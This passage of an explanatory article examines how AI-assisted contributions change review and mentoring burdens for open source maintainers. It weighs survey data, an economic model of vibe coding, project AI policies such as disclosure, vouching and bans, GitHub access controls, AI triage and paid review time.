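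Both cases therefore depend on whether the people who save time also do the extra work. Many do, since plenty of maintainers also write code. A maintainer who saves ten hours on writing code and spends four more on reviews gains six hours, while one who only reviews loses four, though both would say in a survey that reviews take longer. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether the maintainers who complain of longer reviews also save the most time on their own code. If they do, AI mostly changes how maintainers spend their time. If the savings go mainly to people who don't review, AI moves work from contributors to maintainers.

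Research on earlier AI tools partly supports both cases. Sam Boysel, the survey's lead author, studied the introduction of GitHub's coding tool Copilot with Manuel Hoffmann and others. According to an article on the website of PyTorch, a machine learning library, developers who got the tool spent more time writing code and much less on project management. That could be good news if AI removed the need for tedious coordination, but it could also mean that people neglected work that others then had to do.

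*Charting Uncertain Waters* (Feng, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites another study of Copilot in open source, which found that projects' output rose by 6.5% and participation by 5.4%. More participation is a sign of health if the newcomers stay. But Chen and Stratton found that extra pull requests did not clearly lead to more finished work even inside companies, where a manager could have moved the saved hours to reviewing.

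### How reviews train future maintainers

Maintainers review a change to decide whether to merge it, but contributors have always learned from reviews too, and maintainers have learned whom to trust. When the contributor in the earlier example sends her fix for accented file names, the maintainer asks whether folder names cause the same crash. To answer, she has to find out how the program handles names. Her next pull request will probably cover both cases without anyone asking. After a year of such exchanges, she may be able to spot the same mistake in a stranger's code, and the maintainers will know from her answers whether they can trust her with merge rights.

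Code review serves as an apprenticeship, although few projects call it one. Feng and colleagues write that almost every open source contributor has mentored somebody or had a mentor, often without either person calling it mentoring. Teaching through review takes little extra effort because the maintainer has to review the change anyway.

If the contributor pastes the maintainer's question into an AI tool and sends back the answer, the code may be just as good, but she learns little about the program. The maintainers also can't tell whether she would notice the next mistake herself, so they have less reason to give her more responsibility. A project could merge fifty pull requests this way without gaining anyone new who can review.

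Using AI to review code can have the same effect. If an AI tool reviews a newcomer's first attempts and a maintainer reads only the last one, the newcomer gets answers within minutes and the maintainer saves time. But they barely interact, and the maintainer never sees how the newcomer responds to criticism, which counted most in a newcomer's favour with the reviewers Rahman and colleagues studied.

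Feng and colleagues give a broader account of these possibilities, using four questions from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, known as the tetrad: what does a technology strengthen, what does it make obsolete, what does it bring back from the past, and what does it turn into when people take it to extremes? They apply these questions to an open source community's tasks, technology, people and organisation. The table summarises their answers for reviewing and mentoring.

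| Use of AI | Strengthens | Makes obsolete | Brings back | Turns into, at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with code review | Speed of feedback | Long waits and minor style checks | Detailed discussion of design | Impersonal reviews that weaken ties between people |
| AI as a mentor | Help at any hour | Office hours and formal mentoring | Informal learning among peers | Copying answers without understanding them |

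The framework is useful because it treats good and bad results as outcomes of the same tool. A newcomer who asks an AI tool to explain the code before changing it may arrive with better questions, leaving the maintainer free to spend the review on design. AI mentors may also help where human ones are scarce. For example, contributors from minority groups often have few senior mentors with a similar background, and those few can burn out from the demand. But the seven researchers developed their scenarios by brainstorming, and they describe the paper as conceptual, not empirical. The scenarios can help identify what to look for, but they don't establish how often either outcome occurs.

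The survey's result on mentoring is slight evidence against the hopeful scenario so far. If AI mentors were already replacing human ones on a large scale, we would expect more maintainers to say that newcomers need less help. The Linux Foundation seems to agree that people still have to mentor newcomers, since its press release calls for continued investment in human mentorship.

Whether easier entry helps a project depends on how many newcomers stay. Suppose maintainers spend an hour mentoring each of 100 newcomers a year, and two of them become maintainers who each contribute 100 hours of reviewing. The project gains 100 hours overall. If AI doubles the number of newcomers and four stay, it gains 200 hours. But if still only two stay, maintainers spend 200 hours mentoring and get 200 hours of reviewing back, so the project gains no time overall.

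GitHub records suggest that it has become easier to submit a pull request but not to get one merged. Afroz and colleagues found that one-time contributors in 2025 submitted 5.8% more pull requests than forecast, while the share merged was 18.2% lower than forecast. Together, these changes imply about 13% fewer merged pull requests than forecast. This is only a rough guide to newcomers, because the group excludes anyone who came back with another pull request.

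Any loss of future maintainers would also take time to appear, so a single survey in 2026 would mostly miss it. If it takes three years to train a maintainer, a project that trained nobody in 2026 would look healthy until 2029, and its faster output might hide the problem until then.

### What happens if users disappear behind an AI tool?

AI could also weaken open source without anyone submitting low-quality AI-generated contributions. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this possibility. In vibe coding, an AI agent selects and combines open source packages for the user, who may never read the packages' documentation, report a bug or even know their names.

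In the model, each package has a single developer, who builds it before knowing how good it will be and then decides whether releasing it is worth the work of documentation and upkeep. Users choose a package and decide whether to use it directly or through AI. Developers also use existing packages to build new ones, so anything that makes packages easier to use also makes new ones easier to build.

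The most important assumption in the main version of the model is that developers benefit only from direct users, through reputation, job offers or paying customers. If a share v of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level. When v is 70%, developers keep 30% of the old reward per user.

The table applies the model's formulas to that case, using the values Koren and colleagues prefer. They use 3 or 4 for how easily users switch between direct use and AI, and the table uses 3. In the short run, only developers use AI and their rewards stay the same. In the long run, users have also switched to AI.

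| Change from a world without vibe coding | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that developers start | +16% | −74% |
| Packages that they release | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of released packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

AI is equally productive in both columns, so the loss comes entirely from the fall in rewards. Faster development offsets only a little of it. At 70% AI use, the average reward per user could fall by about 11% before developers started fewer projects than they would without vibe coding. To stay within that limit, AI users would have to bring developers at least 84% of the reward that direct users do.

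Some evidence supports the mechanism. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing websites, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind. But Tailwind fits the assumption unusually well because it found customers through its documentation, and a volunteer with a full-time job may have had no such income to lose.

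In the model, attention from users is also purely a reward. For a maintainer who has too many questions to answer, that attention is partly extra work, and having fewer direct users might be a relief. Each package has one developer and no outside contributors, so the model has no reviews, mentoring or slop and can't show whether faster development increases review burden. It does show that a project could lose its maintainers even if every pull request were good, provided that those maintainers depend on attention from users and AI takes most of it away.

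Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out companies that sell software licences or subscriptions to many clients. These companies can charge for access directly, whether a person or an AI agent uses the product.

### Reasons for optimism

On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation released *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026*, a survey of 225 founders and business leaders at companies built on open source. Of these, 72% said that AI had a net positive impact on their company. Nearly twice as many companies had opened up their core product in response to AI as had closed it. Brand recognition and trust was the main competitive advantage for 57% of respondents.

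These results show that many companies with money at stake don't see openness as a liability. If trust is worth more to them than code, they have a commercial reason to look after maintainers. But a founder can truthfully report a net gain while the company's reviewers work longer hours, because higher sales can outweigh the extra cost. The survey also couldn't include any companies that AI had put out of business.

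If AI saves a company's programmers 200 hours a month, the company can also assign 40 of those hours to reviews. Most volunteer projects can't assign work this way, so the 72% is compatible with a much worse situation in those projects, including the ones whose code the same companies use.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 151 projects whose developers had acknowledged using AI. Code churn, a measure of how much code people change or replace over time, did not generally increase after the projects adopted AI. This is some reassurance about the code itself, since developers would probably have had to rewrite more of it if AI had filled the projects with careless code. But projects that are open about AI may also be more careful with it, and churn doesn't include the time that maintainers spend on changes they reject.

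*The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) makes a more general argument for optimism. AI agents can now rebuild a program in about a week, but the copy doesn't come with the community that improves the original. For example, the internet company Cloudflare has vinext, an alternative to the web framework Next.js. Cloudflare's agents check Next.js for changes every day, so vinext still depends on the Next.js team. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun had no revenue and anyone could copy its code for free, so Bleasel concludes that Anthropic was paying for the people who work on it.

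If that is right, experienced maintainers become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce, and projects have more reason to spend the hours they save on training maintainers. But these examples involve well-known software and wealthy buyers, and few projects will receive such an offer. Bleasel also notes that a growing number of maintainers no longer accept any pull requests. That saves them the reviewing, but newcomers can no longer learn the project by having a maintainer review their work.

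## What can a project do about the review burden?

A project can reduce its review burden by receiving fewer pull requests, spending less time on each or adding maintainer hours. Most remedies projects have tried are rules for contributors. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35% of projects formally permitted AI contributions, 10% banned them and the rest had no policy yet.

Rudra also reports that 26% of projects have no way of verifying AI-assisted contributions. This probably doesn't mean their maintainers merge code unread. According to Zorz, the usual checks are trusting known contributors or reading the code, which is ordinary review. Some of the 26% may read the code without counting that as a check on AI.

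Sixty-one percent of contributors say they fully check and test AI-generated code, and one in five never disclose it. These groups may overlap, since someone who tests everything may see no reason to name the tool.

In its press release, the Linux Foundation recommends clear contribution policies, a standard way to attribute and verify AI-assisted work, and continued investment in human mentorship. Rudra's summary of the report also lists testing and documentation. The published findings don't compare projects that have policies with projects that don't, so these recommendations are based on the foundation's judgement.

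### What existing rules require

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) has the most detailed count of AI policies. Hora and Robbes took the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects with at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026, and searched their contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents". They read the 158 matches and discarded 45, for example because the project was itself about AI. Adding projects that keep a separate AI policy file brought the total to 118 policies.

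| Rule on AI | Policies | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes it | 60 | 51% |
| Permits it without encouraging it | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids it | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a human to check and answer for the work | 88 | 74% |

Some of these rules are less strict than the table suggests. Hora and Robbes count Electron, a framework for desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, but its policy only encourages disclosure. The 26 restrictive policies include outright bans, but also the policy of the social network Mastodon, which "generally" doesn't encourage AI-assisted work. Restrictive policies are equally common in the survey, where about 12 of the 54 projects with a formal policy (22%) ban AI.

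The studies differ much more on how many projects have a policy. Hora and Robbes found a policy in about 12% of popular projects, while the survey's figure is 45%. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) covers 86 organisations, 72 of which (84%) have a formal policy. Kate Holterhoff, who compiled it, started with 32 organisations and added most of the others between February and April 2026, many after readers told her about policies she had missed. A list that grows this way will contain few organisations without a policy.

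But the 12% may be too low, because Hora and Robbes searched only certain files. In their study of how 67 highly visible projects govern AI contributions, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) also collected pull request templates, security guidelines, files of instructions for AI agents and discussion threads. A rule that a project keeps only in a template would be missing from Hora and Robbes's 118.

RedMonk's collection is more useful because its policies vary. Most of them allow AI, but under very different conditions. Holterhoff reads them as more concerned with quality and reviewers' time than with copyright. Many projects that are strict about AI in code make exceptions for documentation and translations.

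Maintainers also keep changing the rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), published in September, extends the count by Hora and Robbes to 2,000 popular projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, with 281 policies in all. It describes how maintainers revise their policies to tighten quality checks, clarify disclosure, hold people accountable and restrict AI use. Some have extended the rules to AI-generated reviews. These revisions suggest that the first versions often weren't enough, though maintainers could also have been responding to new tools.

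### Disclosure

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add a line beginning "Assisted-by:" to the description of a change, naming the AI tool and model. This takes the contributor a few seconds. It can help a reviewer decide what to look for, such as calls to functions that don't exist. If a tool turns out to make a particular mistake, maintainers can also use these lines to find other changes made with it.

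Rudra objects that disclosure only works if the people sending slop make the effort, and that they rarely do. Vanderose supports this, finding a 14% disclosure rate for flagged slop, including 1% who disclosed only after a maintainer asked.

If careful contributors disclose more often than careless ones, the label can even mislead maintainers. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted pull requests, of which 70 are sound and 30 are slop. If 80% of the sound ones and 14% of the slop are labelled, about 60 pull requests have a label, and only about four of those are slop. Slop makes up 7% of the labelled group and 65% of the unlabelled one. A maintainer who gave labelled changes extra scrutiny would mostly be checking the work of careful contributors. Searching the unlabelled pull requests doesn't solve the problem either, because they are mixed in with code that people wrote by hand.

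Extra scrutiny would also give honest contributors a reason to stop disclosing their use of AI. Some projects try to prevent this. The project behind Deno, a program for running JavaScript, says there is no penalty for using AI, and Electron's policy says disclosure isn't meant to police which tools people use.

Vague wording makes disclosure policies harder to follow. Hora and Robbes found policies that require disclosure only of "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" AI use, terms that two honest people could interpret differently. Projects have also adopted incompatible labels, according to RedMonk. The foundation's call for standard attribution would address the labeling problem and help anyone who wants to count AI-assisted changes across projects, but it would do little for a maintainer with a full queue.

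A few projects have decided against requiring disclosure. ClickHouse, a database, treats AI as an ordinary development tool and leaves contributors free to mention it or not. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers four policies that a project can copy. One of them, "Human Responsible", forbids disclosure notes and instead requires the contributor to take full ownership of the work.

### A person who answers for the change

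Three quarters of the policies that Hora and Robbes studied require a human to check AI-assisted work and take responsibility for it. Contributors to Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, should be able to explain every line they submit. The maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, accept AI-assisted work if a person understands it, but don't allow autonomous agents. Rudra notes that contributors to LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, can also submit AI-generated code under certain conditions.

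Such rules usually let contributors choose their tools. *Why trustworthy AI starts with community governance* (Wheeler, 2026), a post on Red Hat's blog, describes the Linux distribution Fedora's policy as a balance between transparency and contributors' autonomy.

The rule is meant to make authors do the checking that AI made easy to skip. This might take an author an hour, but the maintainer would then start with a change that somebody had already tested. The rule changes nothing for the 61% who say they already do this, so it can only help with the others.

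Many of those others will never read the rule, but it can still save time when they break it. A maintainer can ask one question about the change, close the pull request if the author can't answer, and link to the policy instead of writing an explanation. Maintainers do use rules this way. In Vanderose's data, breaking a project's AI rules was among the most common reasons they gave.

Asking a contributor one question works less well if they paste back an AI tool's answer. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, tries to prevent this by telling people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI's help. But nobody can check in a written exchange whether a contributor had that help.

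Many projects require contributors to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. According to RedMonk, the Linux Foundation and the emulator project QEMU approach AI partly by asking whether a contributor can sign the certificate truthfully. A signature may settle the legal question of who had the right to submit a change, but it doesn't make the change easier to review.

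RedMonk also found that few policies deal with agents that submit code without a person prompting them. One exception is Matplotlib, a Python charting library, which bans automated tools from posting AI-generated content. If an agent's owner isn't paying attention, nobody will answer a maintainer's questions, so a project that holds people responsible for their submissions also needs a way to close these quickly.

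### Letting fewer pull requests in

Curl's limit of two open pull requests per contributor is among the mildest restrictions. Maintainers don't have to decide who used AI, and no single contributor can fill the queue. But the limit doesn't stop a hundred strangers from sending one pull request each. It may mostly slow down regular contributors, who sent nearly all the additional pull requests in the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied.

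Ghostty has gone further. It first required contributors to disclose AI use. On 22 January 2026 it adopted a full AI policy, noting that the number of bad pull requests had risen roughly tenfold or more, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. The policy banned AI-assisted pull requests that weren't tied to an issue the maintainers had accepted. It also let the project permanently block people for submitting AI output they hadn't verified.

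On 15 February Ghostty added a vouching system. First-time contributors must now introduce themselves in a discussion, in their own words and without AI, before they can send a pull request. If nobody has vouched for them, the project closes their pull requests automatically. Maintainers can therefore turn a stranger away after reading a short message instead of a code change. Open source has long relied on personal trust. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that the Linux kernel operates as a "web of trust".

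The drawing library tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors and reopen only selected ones. Telerik describes this as a temporary policy. Steve Ruiz of tldraw argued that an open pull request commits the maintainers to considering it seriously, so they have to be selective about which stay open. Some of the AI-generated changes he received were formally correct, but the contributors had often misunderstood the code or didn't respond to follow-up questions.

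An obvious objection to barriers is that they turn away good newcomers. An invented example helps to weigh that loss against maintainers' time. Suppose newcomers send a project 30 pull requests a month, 20 of them slop and 10 sound. Maintainers need 20 minutes to recognise slop and 30 minutes to review a sound change, but only three minutes for a first look at an introduction or a closed pull request.

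Under vouching, assume that half of the people sending slop don't bother to introduce themselves, two of the ten good newcomers give up, and maintainers wrongly approve two of the remaining slop senders. Under selective reopening, assume that the first look likewise lets two pieces of slop through and leaves two sound changes closed.

| Rule for newcomers | Maintainers' time per month | Sound changes lost |
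|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11 hours 40 minutes | 0 |
| Vouching | 5 hours 34 minutes | 2 |
| Close first, reopen some | 6 hours 10 minutes | 2 |
| Close everything | None | 10 |

In this example, vouching saves about 73 hours a year but loses 24 good newcomers. If someone who becomes a maintainer contributes 100 hours of reviewing, the project breaks even when about 3% of those 24 would have become maintainers. Above that, it loses more reviewing time than it saves. The break-even point is lower if maintainers stay for several years, because each one contributes more hours.

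The result depends heavily on whether a three-minute look can separate good newcomers from bad ones. It should screen out people who can't say what they want to change or why, but it works much less well on polished slop. A newcomer who is shy or writes poor English may also make a worse first impression than someone who broke the rule and had AI write the introduction.

Even if bad pull requests at Ghostty fell after February, vouching might not be the cause. A project tends to adopt strict rules when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad months are often followed by better ones anyway. The tools can also change in the same months, as they did around the time curl ended its bug bounty. A before-and-after comparison at one project therefore shows only an association. To estimate a rule's effect, researchers would need to compare projects that adopted it with similar projects that hadn't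 yet, and to count newcomers who gave up as well as hours saved.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub now provides some of these barriers. Maintainers can limit who opens issues and pull requests, and they can reserve pull requests for collaborators, the people a project has already given permission to change its code. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes this as part of a broader reduction in the ways outsiders can take part, although the source code stays public.

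The setting saves more time than a rule because maintainers never see the unwanted pull requests. It also works on people who don't read policies. But it sorts people by their existing permissions, not by the quality of their work, so it blocks a first-time contributor with an excellent fix along with someone sending slop. If a project also restricts issues, some users may have no easy way to report bugs.

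GitHub writes that most contributors act in good faith, but that even well-meant submissions can overwhelm maintainers when there are too many. This is a reasonable argument for temporary limits when submissions surge. A project could stop accepting contributions from newcomers for a month while it works through its backlog, then reopen with a rule it has time to enforce.

Chiang accepts that limits reduce volume but argues that they don't solve the problem of trust. In two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted, so keeping strangers out wouldn't have stopped either one. In Chiang's view, projects lack the capacity to review code and need to manage more carefully what each trusted account may do. Restricting outsiders can increase review capacity only if maintainers spend the hours they save on reviewing.

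### Bans and the problem of detection

The Linux distribution Gentoo bans AI-generated contributions, as do QEMU and the operating system NetBSD. RedMonk found that bans were at first most common in low-level software like this, but have since spread to projects such as the image editor GIMP and the game OpenTTD. On 11 November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans.

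Projects' rules on AI-generated contributions vary in scope. The search engine Meilisearch forbids AI-generated content in external contributions, including comments on issues, but this wording doesn't cover its own team. The C library collection stb also rejects bug reports that AI has reviewed or analysed. Immich, a photo management program, gives review time as the reason for its request, because its maintainers find that AI-generated code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth.

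A ban on AI-assisted contributions is simple to state, and it spares maintainers from debating how much AI is too much. It will probably deter people who follow rules, including careful contributors whose AI-assisted changes would have been worth merging. The careless contributors it was meant to stop can deny using AI, and maintainers can't reliably prove otherwise.

Suspicion also becomes less accurate when a ban works, because fewer pull requests involve AI. Suppose a maintainer recognises 80% of AI-assisted pull requests and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. If 40 of 100 pull requests involve AI, the maintainer suspects 32 correctly and 6 wrongly. If a ban reduces the 40 to 10, a maintainer who spots AI at the same rates suspects 8 correctly and 9 wrongly, so more than half of the suspicions are false.

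It is fairer to judge pull requests by faults that anyone can check. A failed build, a missing test or a fix for a problem that doesn't exist is a good reason to close a pull request, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Maintainers then don't need to detect AI use, but they still have to find the fault.

A ban can also exclude useful work. A rule like stb's would have shut out almost all of the accurate security reports that curl received in 2026. The people who found those flaws might have kept quiet or published them elsewhere, and the flaws would have stayed in the program.

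Axios reports that some maintainers now bar anyone who submits bad AI-generated reports. Unlike a ban on AI tools, this spares careful AI users. It works well against repeat offenders whose accounts are tied to their real names and reputations, but it does little against someone who sends one bad change and never comes back, or who opens a new account.

### Using AI to sort the queue

Three in four maintainers in the survey already use AI to help vet submissions. A project could also run an AI tool on every submission to flag duplicates and missing tests before a maintainer opens it. This would save maintainers time, and careless contributors couldn't avoid the check the way they can ignore a policy.

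The savings depend on what maintainers do with the pull requests the tool flags. Suppose 25 of 100 pull requests are slop, and the tool flags 20 of them along with 10% of the 75 sound ones. If the project closes everything flagged, slop falls from 25% of the queue to about 7%, but the project also rejects those sound changes without anyone reading them. Newcomers would probably lose the most, because their code looks less familiar.

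If a maintainer instead spends five minutes looking at each flagged pull request, and 20 minutes recognising each piece of slop the tool missed, sorting out the slop takes about 4 hours, compared with 8 hours 20 minutes without the tool. The project keeps most of the time saving, and the maintainer can catch good changes that were flagged by mistake. These error rates are invented, and a project would have to measure its own by checking a sample of what the tool flagged and what it let through.

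AI reviews don't always help. Long AI-generated reviews from outsiders on other people's pull requests give maintainers more to read, which may be why some policies now cover them. An AI tool can also miss the same architectural problem as the model that wrote the code, since both may lack information about the project's plans. In that case, its approval is weak evidence that the change belongs in the program.

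Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, whom RedMonk quotes, worries about maintainers who work in isolation and don't know that AI-generated reports are common. They may spend a long time on a false report before suspecting anything. Sharing examples between projects would help these maintainers more than another rule, and it takes little effort. Stormy's Corner argues that maintainers also need AI tools that help them and time to work out how AI affects their projects. Learning a new tool adds work at first, which is hard to take on with a full queue.

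### Paying for review time

Paid time is the only one of these measures that directly adds hours for review. It doesn't depend on contributors obeying rules or on anyone detecting AI, and it doesn't turn newcomers away. It also helps maintainers handle accurate submissions like those that overloaded curl's maintainers, which a slop filter shouldn't remove.

A project may need only a little paid reviewing at first. In the earlier example, ten maintainers had 40 hours a week between them and 65 pull requests took about 43 hours, so half a day of paid reviewing a week would stop the backlog from growing. If submissions then rose by another 30%, reviewing would take about 56 hours, and the project would need two paid days a week. Paying reviewers can cover the growth for a while, but a project that relies on this alone will need more money every time submissions rise.

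The main obstacle to paying reviewers is the lack of reliable funding that Zorz describes. A grant that ends after a year can leave volunteers with a larger project and no more time to maintain it than before. Hiring also takes time, since a newly paid reviewer who doesn't know the code will need help from the people who are already overloaded.

Instead of giving money, companies can let their employees review changes for projects the company depends on. Those employees may already know the software and need less training, but their employer can withdraw them or steer them towards the changes it wants. Paying an existing maintainer avoids the training. If that maintainer now reviews after a full day's work elsewhere, the pay can also let them cut back on that work and review more without giving up more evenings.
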